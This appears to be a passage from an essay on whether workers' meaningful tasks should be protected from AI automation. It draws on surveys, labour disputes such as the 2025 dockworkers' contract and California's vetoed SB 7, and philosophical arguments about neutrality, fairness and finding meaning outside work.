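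She may have little reason to expect that. In the Ipsos survey from Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 46% of workers with a college degree thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. More than a fifth of workers earning under $50,000 expected it to make their tasks harder or less fulfilling. Gallup polls suggest the benefits so far have followed the same pattern. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users are more likely to hold quality jobs already. *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs* (Peck, 2026) reports that only about four in ten American workers say they have a decent job.

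Employers would mostly object to losing control over who does what, even if it cost them little. But a studio that sells hand-drawn sketches might welcome a rule that stopped rivals from undercutting it with machines. AI developers would lose sales if governments reserved tasks for people, though they would lose fewer if employers could still buy AI to assist with those tasks.

Customers may side with workers where they think a machine shouldn't do the job. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, summarises a study by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School that asked 2,357 people about 940 occupations. Americans accepted automation in about 30% of the occupations today and in 58% if AI became better and cheaper than a person, which leaves 42% where even that wasn't enough. Almost everyone accepted AI as a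 tool that supports human work. Harvard's HBS AI Institute advises companies to keep people involved in "morally sensitive tasks", but these may not be the tasks that workers enjoy.

Unions could be the strongest supporters, but only if they have bargaining power left over from protecting jobs and pay.

How hard a group fights also depends on how much each member has at stake, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule is worth $10,000 a year to each of 10,000 designers and costs 50 million customers $3 a year each. The designers gain $100 million and the customers lose $150 million, but few customers will write to a politician about $3. A bad rule could therefore pass if nobody else opposed it. But employers and AI developers also have large stakes, and they usually have more money than designers.

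Jacobs's results suggest that a party promising to protect people's work, and not only their income, might also win support from workers who value their jobs for more than pay. Workers who mainly value their pay were the most in favour of redistribution. But among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, political pessimism and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose most steeply for those who value work for purpose, companionship or status. Jacobs suggests that losing these things may help explain why welfare payments haven't stopped workers displaced by technology from turning to right-wing populist parties. The evidence is a correlation, though, and pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politics.

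### A dock contract and a vetoed bill

American dockworkers have shown that a union can restrict automation if it can impose large costs quickly. In October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The strike ended with an agreement on pay that left automation for later. In December, Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly sided with the union. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 rules out fully automated terminals and protects jobs when employers introduce semi-automated equipment. Employers can't easily reopen those terms before the contract expires in September 2030.

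Californian unions failed to get a weaker measure into law. Senate Bill 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have required employers to tell workers about software that makes decisions about them, and would have barred employers from disciplining or firing anyone based on that software alone. The California Labor Federation sponsored the bill and business groups opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He shared the concern about misuse but objected that the bill would impose unfocused notice requirements even on businesses using harmless tools.

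The state has since acted through privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026. They give many employers until January 2027 to start telling people when they use automated technology for significant employment decisions. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also introduced a revised version in 2026.

Dockworkers were fighting for jobs and pay, and the California bill was about fair treatment. Nobody in either dispute had to argue about which tasks are meaningful. The dock contract protects tiring and dangerous work as well as any work that people enjoy. A law on meaningful tasks could also face Newsom's objection, because almost any office software does a task that somebody might have liked to do.

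The next dispute in Europe is over the planned Quality Jobs Act. European unions want binding rules, while employers' organisations argue that existing law is enough. The European Commission began consulting both sides in December 2025 on subjects such as algorithmic management, health and safety, and subcontracting, and scheduled a formal proposal for the end of 2026. The Act could give workers more protection from software that assigns and monitors their work, but the plans don't include a right to keep a task because it is meaningful. Any proposal also needs approval from the European Parliament and national governments, which could take years.

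### Should the state prefer meaningful work?

Many liberal philosophers think the state should be neutral between different ideas of a good life. In *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism* (1987), Richard Arneson used this principle to argue against a right to meaningful work. Some people want absorbing work, but others would rather have higher pay or shorter hours, and a state that guarantees meaningful work favours the first group's tastes. Arneson thought it fairer to distribute resources justly and let people decide how much of their share to give up for meaningful work. Unlike Nozick's market argument, Arneson's doesn't assume that the existing distribution of income is fair.

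Under its meaning floor, the studio spent $30 a day on sketching that the designer valued at only $18. If it had given her the $30 in cash, she could have paid the studio for the same three hours of sketching or bought something she liked better.

People differ in how much they look to work for meaning. According to Jacobs, 79% of workers who mainly value their pay would spend their time on leisure or travel if they had a guaranteed income and no job. Susskind cites a survey of 17 advanced economies in which only 25% of adults mentioned their occupation or career when asked what gives their life meaning.

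Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog replied to this kind of argument in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016). They identify four goods that work can provide: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. People with very different ideas of a good life can want all four. Since work takes up so much of most adults' time, someone who can't get these goods at work will have trouble getting them elsewhere. Giving people access to them would then be more like providing education than subsidising a hobby.

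This is a good argument for designing jobs so that everyone has some chance of obtaining these goods, but a weaker argument for keeping any particular task. The designer might become excellent at directing an AI and win recognition from clients for the results. The argument therefore supports duties like Norway's better than it supports a law that reserves sketching for people.

Neutrality is also harder to achieve than it looks. A government that pays people a basic income and leaves them to find their own purpose assumes they can find one. Susskind points out that policymakers often make such assumptions without stating them.

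A government could avoid much of the problem by giving workers rights that they can sell. Suppose the designer had a right to three hours of sketching a day. The studio would save $30 if she gave it up, and she values it at $18, so they could agree on, say, $24. A designer who valued the sketching at $45 would keep it. Neither designer would have to accept the state's view of what matters. However, workers who are short of money might sell too cheaply. The price would also leave out any benefit to colleagues, which is one reason a state might not allow the sale.

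Some policies don't raise the neutrality problem. If an invention makes workers everywhere feel replaceable, as in Gans's model, taxing it corrects for a harm that market prices don't reflect. The state can do this without judging that meaning is better than money, just as it can tax pollution without a theory of the good life.

### Whose pleasure, and at whose expense?

Keeping a worker's favourite task from AI can harm the people she serves. Suppose 100 patients in a hospital have a cancer that shows up on a scan. A radiologist would miss 10 of the cancers and an AI would miss 5. If the hospital leaves the scans to the radiologist because she finds the work meaningful, five more patients go undiagnosed, and most people would rightly think her enjoyment doesn't justify that.

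Patients may still want the radiologist involved. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than people. Of those asked, 81% chose a combination of the two, 14% a human alone, and 3% AI alone. But they wanted a second opinion for their own sake, so their preference doesn't entitle the radiologist to read scans without AI.

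The objection defeats a meaning-first rule, which leaves out the patients. It doesn't defeat the net-cost rule if we count the harm from extra mistakes against human work. Participants in Collins and colleagues' experiment seem to have reasoned this way, since they required more enjoyment to accept a loss of accuracy when the stakes were high.

Reserving work for people could also raise prices. If lawyers could insist on drafting every will themselves, wealthy clients would pay and some poorer families would go without a will. The harm is smaller if the protected product is a luxury, such as a hand-drawn logo, or if the state pays for the protection through taxes that fall mainly on the rich.

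Measuring meaning in money creates a less obvious unfairness, even under the net-cost rule. Suppose a lawyer earning $100 an hour would give up $15 of it to keep drafting, and a care assistant earning $15 an hour would give up $3 to keep talking with residents. An AI could save their employers $10 an hour on either task. The lawyer keeps her task and the care assistant loses hers, even though the care assistant would give up a larger share of her pay (20%, compared with 15%). A fairer rule could give more weight to money from people who have less of it, but employers would have no reason to adopt it voluntarily.

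Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel proposed a more radical solution in 1991 as part of "participatory economics", their design for an economy without private owners or markets. Every worker would have a balanced job complex, a bundle of tasks about as desirable and empowering as everyone else's. People in unusually pleasant workplaces would do some less pleasant work elsewhere. Albert and Hahnel also worried about power. They thought that if a few people do all the planning and the rest only carry out instructions, the planners will end up in charge even if everyone has a vote.

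Suppose five people share 40 hours of absorbing work, which they rate 8 out of 10, and 60 hours of dull work, which they rate 3. In an ordinary workplace, two of them might do all the absorbing work and the other three might do all the dull work. With balanced jobs, each does 8 absorbing hours and 12 dull ones, for an average rating of 5. The table shows what happens if an AI then takes over 30 hours and they share the rest.

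| What the AI takes | Absorbing hours each | Dull hours each | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 30 dull hours | 8 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 30 absorbing hours | 2 | 12 | 3.7 |

All five now have the same reason to want the AI to take the dull work. In the ordinary workplace, the two people with absorbing jobs would want this too, but the other three might fear losing half their hours.

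The main drawback is the loss of specialisation. If the absorbing work is surgery, the group has to train five surgeons instead of two, and each gets less practice. Albert and Hahnel reply that existing economies waste the talents of people who never get the chance to train. That is true, but it doesn't make training cheaper. AI might reduce the loss if it helped less experienced people do skilled work well.

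People also disagree about which tasks are dull. The Austrian factory workers' rankings of assembly tasks had little in common, so a bundle that looked balanced on average would suit few of them. If one person likes planning and another likes packing, both would be better off trading tasks than doing equal shares of each. Employers and unions could still apply a modest version of the idea when AI removes dull tasks, by sharing out the absorbing work that remains instead of leaving it with the people who already had it.

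### Could people find meaning elsewhere?

If people can find as much meaning outside work, there may be no need to protect meaningful work. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) quotes several philosophers who take this view. John Danaher argues that people can achieve excellence, social contribution, community and status through hobbies and voluntary activities. These are essentially Gheaus and Herzog's four goods. Danaher thinks people seldom find them outside work because they have to spend their time earning a living, which automation could change. Mark Coeckelbergh adds that if jobs were the only thing of value, we should want more illness, since it creates jobs.

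The studio could test this argument by offering the designer free time. When she sketches all day, the studio produces 20 sketches and 8 invoices. It would produce the same if the AI made all the sketches and she did the 8 invoices in the morning and went home at lunchtime. The studio could pay her the same in either case.

If she values an hour of sketching at $15 more than an hour of invoicing, a full day of sketching is worth an extra $120 to her. To match that, each of her four free hours would have to be worth $30 more than an hour of invoicing. If drawing at home is only as good as drawing at work, she should stay at the studio. For the designer who values sketching at only $6 an hour more than invoicing, free time has to be worth just $12 an hour more, so she may well prefer to leave early. Danaher's argument is therefore a good reason to offer shorter hours as an alternative, but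 not to assume that everyone would choose them.

Scripter objects that sources of meaning aren't interchangeable. People's projects and identities develop over years in a particular society. Someone whose life has taken shape around her work may be unable to take up other activities that are just as worthwhile, or better, and those activities may not make up for what she has lost. A designer who has drawn for 20 years could enjoy gardening and still have lost something it can't replace.

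Scripter is mainly concerned with a transition in which AI has taken many people's jobs but much of the population still works. Others may then see being out of work as a deficiency rather than an opportunity, and institutions that could give people purpose without jobs may not exist yet. Scripter could be right about these decades of transition even if Danaher is right about a later society that has adjusted to having little work.

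The argument about transition is strongest for people who lose their occupation altogether, which is the case Scripter discusses. A designer loses less if an AI takes over her sketching but she keeps her clients, colleagues and title. The argument also supports protecting people rather than tasks. A government could let existing designers keep their sketching without reserving it for future ones, who could build their lives around something else. If there were 10,000 designers and 500 retired each year, the protection would end after 20 years.

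Such a rule would need a cutoff date, and a student who finished design school a month after it might have spent as long learning to draw as a junior designer the rule protected. It would also give employers a reason to push protected designers out early. If new designers never learned to draw, the last protected ones would have nobody to teach and might lose part of the meaning the rule was supposed to preserve.
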